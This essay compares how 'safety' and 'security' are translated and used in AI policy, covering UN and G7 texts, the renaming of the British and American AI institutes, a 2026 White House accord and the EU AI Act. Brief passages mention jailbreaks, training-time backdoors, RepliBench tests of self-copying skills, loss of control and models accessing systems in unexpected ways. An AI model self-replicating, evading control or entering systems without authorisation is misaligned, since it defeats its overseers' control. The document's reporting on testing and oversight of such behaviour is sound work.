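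Counting roots may understate the differences. The Czech nouns *bezpečnost* and *bezpečí*, for instance, share a root and would count as one. Some of the examples also come from novels and have little to do with engineering, such as a character moving closer to the others "for safety".

Makarova and colleagues also used software to find which other words each word most resembles, based on the contexts in which they appear. The twenty words most similar to Russian *bezopasnost* included words for fire safety, radiation, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism, so in practice the word covers both accidents and attacks. The Polish and Czech lists also included words for comfort, health and hygiene.

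In another experiment in 2023, Makarova and colleagues asked ChatGPT what people associate with each word. It gave very similar lists for the two Bulgarian words, even though translators distinguish between them. They treat this as exploratory, and a chatbot's account of a language is weak evidence about its speakers, but the result suggests that two words may share most of their associations.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the United Nations

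On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution titled in English *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024). The United States introduced it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. UN translators had to render "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the other five official languages, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The UN also publishes a German translation, *Nutzung der Möglichkeiten sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger Systeme der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), which uses the single word *sicherer* where the English has "safe" and "secure".

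| Version | "Safe" | "Secure" | "Trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | *maʾmūna* | *muʾammana* (from the same root) | *mawthūqa* |
| Chinese | *ānquán* | *kěkào* ("reliable") | *zhíde xìnlài* |
| French (draft) | *sûrs* | *sécurisés* ("secured") | *dignes de confiance* |
| Russian | *bezopasnykh* | *zashchishchennykh* ("protected") | *nadezhnykh* |
| Spanish (draft) | *seguros* | *protegidos* ("protected") | *fiables* |
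| Spanish (adopted) | *seguros* | none | *fiables* |
| German | *sicherer* | none | *vertrauenswürdiger* |

The Spanish draft of 11 March was titled *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The version adopted ten days later, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), omits *protegidos* from the title, the definition and the operative paragraphs.

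The change looks editorial rather than political. Between the two versions, the translators also replaced *ciclo vital* with *ciclo de vida*, both of which mean "life cycle", and changed some brackets to dashes. A reviser may have decided that *protegidos* was redundant because *seguros* already meant "secure".

Spanish readers lost little of the content. The adopted preamble still warns of accidents and of threats from malicious actors, and a later paragraph encourages users to report technical vulnerabilities and misuse. But readers can no longer point to a separate word in the title and ask what their government has done about it. The resolution isn't legally binding, so in this case the loss has no direct legal effect.

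The Chinese translators kept three adjectives but used *kěkào* ("reliable") where the English has "secure". A reliable system does its job consistently, which is different from withstanding an attack. *Ānquán* can include security, but the Chinese phrase doesn't list it as a separate requirement. *Kěkào* also translates "reliable" in the resolution's definition of such systems, so a Chinese reader can't tell that the English uses different words in the two places.

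The French draft uses *sûrs* for "safe", which is closer to nuclear usage than to Foncsi's. But grammar may explain this better than any industry's convention, because *sûr* is the everyday French adjective for "safe", however engineers use the nouns.

The same problem occurs where the English text uses a noun. One paragraph calls for investment in safeguards, including "artificial intelligence systems security". The Spanish, Russian and Chinese versions use *seguridad*, *bezopasnost* and *ānquán*, so the phrase could equally mean AI safety. The Russian translators used a separate adjective for "secure" but the shared noun here. The French draft has *sécurité*, which would mean safety by Foncsi's convention. Only the Arabic *amn* fairly clearly means security. A ministry reading the Spanish version could reasonably believe it had followed the recommendation after spending its whole budget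 on preventing accidents.

The English version has a separate word for security but doesn't specify what security requires. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" as one phrase, and the properties it lists include being human-centred, reliable, explainable, ethical and privacy-preserving. None of the listed properties requires a system to withstand an attack, although protecting privacy partly depends on doing so.

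### Peace of mind in Japanese

In October 2023, the G7 group of large industrial democracies published principles for developers of the most advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a provisional translation, *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際指針*. Its statement of aims renders "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI as AI that is *anzen*, *anshin* and trustworthy. *Anzen*, written with the same characters as *ānquán*, means safety, and *anshin* means peace of mind.

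The translators may have chosen *anzen* and *anshin* because the two words are a familiar pair in Japanese public life and sound natural together. But *anshin* means peace of mind, not security. A company can test its security by hiring someone to attack its systems and see whether an outsider could steal a model. To assess *anshin*, it would have to ask its users how they feel, and they might feel fine about a system that anyone could break into.

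The detailed principles are clearer because the ministry used the English loanword *sekyuriti* there. Under them, developers should test their systems for safety (*anzensei*) and *sekyuriti*, and should protect their models, servers and data through physical and cyber *sekyuriti*. But "insider threat safeguards" became *anzen taisaku*, literally "safety measures", so *anzen* also covers protection against disloyal employees.

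*Anshin* also appears outside the statement of aims. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a companion text for everyone involved with AI, *全ての AI 関係者向けの広島プロセス国際指針*. According to this text, people involved at different stages of an AI system's life have different responsibilities for its safety, *anshin* and trustworthiness. Taken literally, this would make a company partly responsible for whether its customers feel at ease.

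Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, uses the English word "safety" in its Japanese name, *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto*, although Japanese has its own word, *anzen*. The only reason may have been to match the names of similar institutes abroad. Still, Japanese officials can now use *sēfuti* and *sekyuriti* to make the English distinction whenever they need it.

### Does one word make one concept?

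Chinese and German engineers can tell the two ideas apart despite the shared word, since they have separate standards for each, as English speakers do. Zhao lists separate Chinese families of standards. GB/T 20438 corresponds to IEC 61508 and covers functional safety, while GB/T 22239 sets requirements for protecting networks. In Germany, IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 are also separate national standards, although both have *Sicherheit* in their titles.

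This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of these standards are local editions of international ones that were already separate before translation. A better example is DIN V 19250, a German pre-standard that sorted industrial protection equipment into eight classes by accident risk. It appeared before the IEC published IEC 61508 in 1998, so German engineers had already developed a separate approach to safety in a language with one word for safety and security.

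English speakers have two words but still mix the ideas. Boholm and colleagues found that everyday English only partly follows the specialists' distinction, and diplomats use both words in the UN definition without distinguishing between them.

Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but argues that because *ānquán* can mean either, writers have to explain which they mean each time. The distinction therefore rarely appears in titles, keywords, course names or checklists. Organisations use these to record what their staff should look for, so a vague word there can lead staff to overlook something.

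Zhao illustrates this with a self-driving car. Its maker argues that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. But an attacker could get around the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car detects objects. If the review documents call both matters "*ānquán* problems", the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and may never request an analysis of possible attackers or proof that the update check works.

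The example is plausible, but Zhao invented it to illustrate the argument and doesn't report a real review that failed this way. Reviewers who work in English can make the same mistake, and Kriaa, who warned of it, did not blame vocabulary. Habit, separate training and a lack of time would explain the oversight just as well. To isolate the effect of the word, someone would have to give the same incomplete file to Chinese-speaking and English-speaking reviewers with similar training and count how many in each group noticed the gap.

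Bulgaria and Croatia offer another possible comparison. Their languages are closely related, but Bulgarian has separate words for safety and security, while Croatian uses one word for both. Both countries apply the EU's AI Act, so if vocabulary matters much in practice, their inspectors will probably ask companies different questions under the same law. But the inspectors also read English guidance and work with colleagues across Europe, which would reduce any effect. The effect of vocabulary should be easier to see where officials draft in their own language from the start, as Chinese officials do with AI rules.

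Zhao proposes introducing a second Chinese word now, without waiting for such evidence. *Ānquán* would keep the meaning "safety", and "security" would be translated as *ānbǎo*, a word already used for protecting people and premises. The Chinese embassy in Peru, for example, uses it for its regular meetings with the Peruvian police. Zhao rejects *ānfáng* because Chinese speakers associate it with cameras, locks and burglar alarms. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term in a note.

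Zhao responds to two likely objections. One is that *ānbǎo* sounds more like a job for guards than for programmers, but Zhao points out that "firewall" was once a builder's term. The other is that safety and security overlap too much to be worth separating. Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments overlap in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each.

The hardest objection is that *ānquán* is already fixed in Chinese laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. Zhao proposes using *ānbǎo* first in new papers and project documents, and expects it to spread if it saves writers trouble and die out if it doesn't.

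## How did "AI safety" come to include security, and why did governments change the word?

English-speaking researchers could choose between "safety" and "security" when they named the field of AI safety, and at first they used "safety" as an engineer would, to mean preventing accidents. Within about five years, they were also using it for research on attackers. By the time Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, the word could cover anything from biased software to biological weapons. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The White House used the word again in December 2026, when it set deadlines for AI companies.

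### From accidents to attacks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave machine-learning researchers one of their first widely read lists of safety problems. (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) All the problems concern accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their main example is a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

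- It knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- It can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it throws away something valuable.
- While trying out new ways to clean, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learns to clean offices, then uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

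Nobody intends harm in these examples, and the harm always comes from the robot, so they count as safety problems under both the intent test and the direction test. Amodei and colleagues mentioned security and deliberate abuse only near the end of the paper, as related problems that other researchers were working on.

Later lists included attackers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, presents simple computer games that test whether a learning program behaves safely. In one, an opponent tries to predict which of two boxes the program will open and hides the reward in the other. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, went further, covering inputs that attackers design to fool a model, hidden behaviour that someone plants during training, and the use of AI to defend computers against hackers.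 John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists, so newcomers with a different vocabulary can't entirely explain the change.

Designers had a good technical reason to study attacks as part of safety, because they will discover the worst a model can do sooner by having someone provoke it than by waiting for it to happen by chance. Chatbots then made safety and security harder to separate. A company that trains a chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas is protecting the public from malicious users, and a jailbreak is an attack on that protection. Companies commonly gave the jobs of building the protection and defending it to people they called safety researchers.

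American research funders kept the subjects apart for longer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to find ways to assure the safety of vehicles and other machines that learn. Two years later it announced another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, to defend models against people who try to fool them. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's civilian research, already had a programme for secure computing when it added one for "safe learning-enabled systems" in 2023. Roughly speaking, a team whose image classifier misread road signs could apply to a safety programme if mud had obscured the signs, and to a security programme if someone had put stickers on them to fool the classifier.

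Governments took up the wider meaning. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its organisers focused on the dangers of people misusing powerful models and people losing control of them. The summit resulted in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the effect on jobs. "Safety" in its title therefore includes misuse, which would be a security matter by the intent test. The report mostly uses "security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from interference such as cyberattacks.

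### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would also get a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

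Ministers and officials were not consistent about how much the renaming changed. The press release dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work, but it also quoted Kyle's promise that the work "won't change". In the same release, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

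The institute's original remit doesn't support "always". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, wanted it to explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI for transport and the emergency services. Hogarth's case is stronger on emphasis, because the institute had tested models for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills from early on.

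"Security" also had an unusual meaning here. Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In each, someone uses a working model to hurt other people. These are security matters by the intent test, but safety matters by the direction test, because the harm goes from the AI system to the people around it. Computer security specialists would probably have expected "security" to mean protecting models from outside threats, such as hackers, data breaches and people who tamper with what a model learns. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on that definition of AI security. Britain already had a National Cyber Security Centre for that work. The institute's new name is closer to "national security", which is what the word mostly meant in the Cold War.

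Loss of control fits the new name least well, because a model that slips out of its developers' control with no attacker involved is a safety problem by both tests. The AI Security Institute was still to work on it. Meyer wrote on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok". Kyle (2025) corrected that impression in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. Citing Bengio's report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

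Kyle's use of Bengio's report was selective. The report lists both loss of control and bias under malfunctions. The institute kept loss of control but dropped bias, so a general distinction between accidents and attacks cannot explain what the government left out.

### The critics and the government's answers

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, criticised the renaming. He told the Independent that dropping bias as a focus could leave "a whole range of harms" to people and society with no one to deal with them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

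The government said that work outside the institute would address bias. Kyle's letter to Onwurah names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on "AI assurance", which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. This answers Birtwistle's complaint that it was unclear whether any plan remained. But the challenge funded a set of projects, whereas the institute had a standing team of scientists with early access to the newest models, which made its attention valuable.

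AI Now, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the use of commercial AI models in defence. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and extract sensitive training data. But Khlaaf feared that officials would examine the models superficially "under the banner of security" and then approve them too early. AI Now's statement called for the kind of independent evaluation that safety-critical systems get, insulated from industry partnerships.

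The timing of the announcement gave Khlaaf's argument some support, because the press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, was responsible for the agreement, and nothing in the press release suggests that it affected any test. Kyle promised in his letter that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", but that promise covers which models are tested, not whether the testers are independent.

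*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, argues that the institute would now consider only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compares this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Its example is a model that malfunctions while running a water system or an electricity grid, which could happen without any criminal involvement. The piece came out on the day of the announcement. Kyle later addressed part of this concern in his letter to Onwurah, which kept loss of control within the institute's remit. The letter does less to address ordinary unreliability, such as a model that gives a grid operator the wrong figure.

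### Did the institute's work change?

The institute's publications are a better guide to its work than ministers' descriptions. Before the renaming, it concentrated on dangerous abilities. In results from May 2024, it tested five unnamed models on their knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, how well they could carry out tasks on their own, and how easily users could jailbreak them. Bias received less attention, though in an early account of its work, in February 2024, the institute pointed to image generators that produced mostly non-white faces when someone asked for a poor white person.

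After the renaming, the institute expanded its work on loss of control. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, which tests for skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, such as obtaining money and computing power. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and listed both preventing misuse and "oversight and control" of highly capable systems among the fund's aims. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend, a problem much closer to the 2016 cleaning robot example than to the work of a security guard or a hacker.

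Research on persuasion also continued. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, some of them at the institute, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This research is close to the "misinformation" in Sunak's remit. It also fits Kyle's stated aim of protecting democracy from people who would use AI against it, which may be why the institute kept this topic when it dropped bias.

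| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Tested models | Still tests models |
| Jailbreaks | Tested models | Still tests models |
| Loss of control | Tested how well models act on their own | Tests skills needed for self-copying, and funds research on control and alignment |
| Persuasion | Part of its work on society | Large experiments on political persuasion |
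| Crime | Part of its remit | A dedicated team, with the Home Office |
| Bias | Part of its remit | Excluded |

Large experiments take a long time to prepare, so some of what the institute published in 2025 may have been planned under its old name, which weakens the comparison. The Alignment Project is stronger evidence, since the institute announced it five months after the renaming. Nobody can know what the institute would have done about bias if it had kept its old name, but the February announcement explicitly removed bias, so staff didn't have to infer this from the word "security".

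The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On its government web page, the institute describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The word "safety" does not appear in the description, and "security" appears only in the institute's name.

### The American names

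The United States also dropped "safety" in 2025, but didn't replace it with "security". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, the standards agency that also publishes the Cybersecurity Framework. Kyle had adopted "security" four months earlier as a more serious word than "safety", but Lutnick treated it as suspect, complaining that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre's work still covered risks to national security.

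MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. The centre did go on testing models. Its stated priorities had changed more than the British institute's, however. In May 2024 the original institute had set out to advance the science of AI safety and to spread good practice. In a presentation from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

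- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the "secure deployment" of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The last two are security aims, and the last is specifically computer security. None of the five is about accidents, although a broad reading of "secure deployment" could include some.

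Other bodies followed:

| When | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Consortium (US) | Artificial Intelligence Consortium |

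The international network brings together the British and American bodies and their counterparts in countries such as Japan and Canada. By December 2025, some members had "safety" in their names, Britain's had "security" and America's had neither. The words "measurement, evaluation and science" in the network's name describe the members' work without specifying which harms they are trying to prevent. All the members could probably have accepted only this kind of name, and scientists who compare test methods can work under it.

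The consortium is a group of outside organisations that helps NIST with guidelines and standards. NIST attributed the shorter name to the group's "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption, and to the need to carry out President Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026). FedScoop noted that the group would keep some of its earlier work but change its scope. In this case the name and the work changed together, and by NIST's account, both changes followed from the president's plan.

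Congress has considered another name for the centre. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would establish the centre permanently in law. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would keep the same abbreviation. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee backed the bill unanimously. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, compared with the at most $10 million that Congress had provided for 2026.

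The drafting had changed since 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill for a centre that would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press. The equivalent clause in the 2026 bill mentions only the evaluation of AI systems. But the committee accepted an amendment from George Whitesides, a Democrat, that would have the centre assess trends in AI systems doing AI research autonomously. Much of the concern about such research is that people could lose control of it, which could happen without an attacker. The committee had thus added a safety subject to the work of a centre for "security", as Kyle had in Britain.

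By late October 2026, the centre had added an S to its abbreviation without waiting for Congress. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the new abbreviation, as does NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November. "SI" in the second title stands for "Super Intelligence", which had by then become the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

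### "Safety" returns to the White House

The administration's attitude to AI companies had begun to change before its vocabulary did. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May, the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to decide which powerful models companies could release. The reason was a new class of models that could find weaknesses in software very quickly. Axios reported that Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, because of "safety concerns". The worry about such a model is that people will use it to break into computers, so journalists were using "safety" in its wide sense, which includes security.

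According to Fortune (2026), the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, which in effect took them off the market, and worked with the company to strengthen their security before allowing them back. By August, officials had a voluntary framework for testing new models but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

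A public agreement followed on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The official title contains neither "safety" nor "security", but an information security magazine called it a "Safety Accord" in its headline (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

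On 3 December, the White House itself used the word "safety". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company promised to set up its own team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety". By the same date, the companies were to announce how they would introduce controls to monitor the "alignment" of models in critical areas, so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

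When a model enters a computer system without authorization, the system's owner has suffered a security breach, whatever the cause. The White House statement treats this as a question of alignment, which means looking for the cause in the model. That is reasonable for a rule aimed at the companies that build models. But the auditors will still have to agree with each company on much of what "model safety" covers, including whether it covers preventing thieves from copying the model. Stan also points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

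### The word or the politics?

The December statement is strong evidence against the idea that the American government had rejected safety work because of the word. "Safety" was removed from the institute's name under the same president whose officials now asked for safety teams. In between, the models' capabilities had changed, and that changed what the White House wanted from the companies.

Politics also explains most of what happened in 2025. Meyer recalls that Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI within days of taking office, and that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that February he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its institute the same week. Meyer took this as a sign that Britain was falling into line with Trump. The British government gave other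 reasons, including public expectations and a rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Meyer's explanation and the government's could both be true, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each reason mattered.

The American government could also change what its AI guidance covered without replacing the word "safety". The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework*, whose title contained neither "safety" nor "security". The administration objected directly to including misinformation and discrimination, much as Kyle had excluded bias by name.

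The "Super Intelligence" campaign was close to an experiment in changing only a word. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that an executive order in September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and policy documents. The order gave the new term the old one's legal definition, so the same laws still covered the same systems. Many officials complied, but some pages used both terms, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old one. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a November briefing where a reporter asked whether an AI error might have grounded every flight in the country. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, corrected "AI" to "SI" before replying that he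 could not rule anything out.

The breadth of "safety" probably also contributed to the change. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people had come to associate the term with emotional harm, which is a highly partisan subject in the United States. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios there was a fear that politicians would treat AI safety as a matter of censorship, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. A politician who disliked one part of "AI safety" could attack all of it, so officials who wanted to protect the rest had a reason to find another name. If researchers had kept to the 2016 meaning, opponents of content rules would have had less reason to object to the word. Vance would probably have objected anyway, because he was also complaining about regulation and excessive caution, and those complaints apply equally to preventing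 accidents.

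## How does EU law on AI draw the line?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, unlike the White House accord, is binding law. Its drafters modelled it on the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Those rules state in general terms what a product must achieve, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with an outside assessor, and attaches the CE mark. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

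Product law mainly aims to stop products from hurting people, so it tends to follow the direction test. The EU's Machinery Regulation lists resistance to foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders among its "health and safety" requirements, because a hacked press can crush a hand as badly as a faulty press can. The AI Act also uses the direction test to decide which components face strict rules. But its requirements for what those components must withstand separate accidents from attacks, which is closer to the intent test.

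### Safety components

Under the Act, AI can become "high-risk" by being a safety component in two ways. The first concerns products. According to the European Commission's help desk, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second concerns critical infrastructure and covers safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, whether or not they need an outside assessment.

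According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, the label brings requirements on risk management, data, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must also have a quality management system and report serious incidents.

Until July 2026, Article 3(14) defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both criteria and explained the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and amended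 texts side by side.

An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. One that decides which lift to send to which floor, to cut waiting times, would not qualify under a new Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as efficiency, convenience or quality control. But if a fault in the dispatching software could send passengers to a floor that is on fire, the software does qualify, because Article 6(1b) includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

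EU law on AI draws the line according to whether a component's failure harms the people around it. The cause can be a software bug or an intruder.

Some products need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Omnibus also stops that requirement from making the AI inside them high-risk. The same would presumably apply to a connected doorbell that needs an assessment only because of its network security.

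Lawmakers narrowed the definition to spare companies unnecessary work. They wrote that the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. In explaining the change, they described confusion between safety and convenience but didn't mention security. The law firm briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) notes that the final text coincided with new draft Commission guidelines on high-risk classification.

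The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules as well, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules take effect is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly.

The AI Act applies only indirectly to some products. Cars and aircraft were always in this group, and the Omnibus added machinery. A neural network that slows a factory robot when someone comes near is therefore no longer directly subject to the Act's technical requirements. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU calls these "health and safety requirements", although they must also reflect the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

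### Recital 55 and cybersecurity tools

Recital 55 concerns safety components in critical infrastructure. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article. The examples in Recital 55 are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Under the recital, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

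Two AI systems that protect the same data centre can therefore be subject to very different requirements. The one that controls the fire alarm is high-risk, while the one that monitors the network for intruders is not. There is a practical case for treating them differently, because security teams often have to change their tools within hours of learning about a new attack, and the Act's documentation requirements could slow them down. Other EU law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to manage their cyber risks.

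The word "solely" narrows the exclusion. Suppose a water company buys an AI system that looks for abnormal commands to its pumps. If the system looks for any abnormal command, including those from a faulty sensor, it also has a safety purpose and is high-risk. If the provider sells it only for catching hackers, recital 55 would exclude it, even if the software is identical. According to the European Union's explanation of the new definition, the provider determines the intended purpose, so providers have a reason to choose the second description.

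The second half of the definition limits that trick. An intrusion detector that can block commands might wrongly block the one that shuts off a contaminated supply. That malfunction would endanger people, so the detector would qualify as a safety component under Article 6(1b), whatever its maker called it. In 2026, lawmakers left cybersecurity off the list of exempt purposes in Article 6(1a), which includes convenience and quality control. The exclusion therefore still rests on a recital, and for a tool like this one, Article 6 supports the opposite conclusion.

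Recital 55 also excludes only cybersecurity. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety. On a literal reading, this includes an AI camera that spots saboteurs climbing the waterworks fence, although most people would call that camera a security device, and it would count as one under the intent test. The camera could therefore be high-risk, while software that looks for the saboteurs' accomplice on the network is not.

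Lawmakers handled airport security more neatly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 49* includes the EU's aviation security law among the sector laws it covers. The article amending that law refers to AI in "security equipment" and doesn't use the term "safety component", but the articles on vehicles do. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's copy of the Act's final provisions, shows this for motorcycles. Future rules for an explosives scanner must therefore take the high-risk requirements into account, but nobody has to treat the scanner as a safety component.

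### The German, French and Spanish texts

The Omnibus has 24 language versions, all equally authentic. The table compares the English version with the European Union's German (*Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), French (*Règlement (UE) 2026/1744*, 2026) and Spanish (*Reglamento (UE) 2026/1744*, 2026) versions.

| English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety component | *Sicherheitsbauteil* | *composant de sécurité* | *componente de seguridad* |
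| safety function | *Sicherheitsfunktion* | *fonction de sécurité* | *función de seguridad* |
| security measures (for personal data) | *Sicherheitsmaßnahmen* | *mesures en matière de sécurité* | *medidas en materia de seguridad* |
| cybersecurity | *Cybersicherheit* | *cybersécurité* | *ciberseguridad* |

Only English uses different words in the second and third rows. French could have used *sûreté* for one of the two but uses *sécurité* for both. A Spanish engineer who reads *componente de seguridad* without the definition might think of a lock or a firewall. Recital 55 is therefore more useful to these readers than to English ones, because it states that a *ciberseguridad* component isn't a *seguridad* component.

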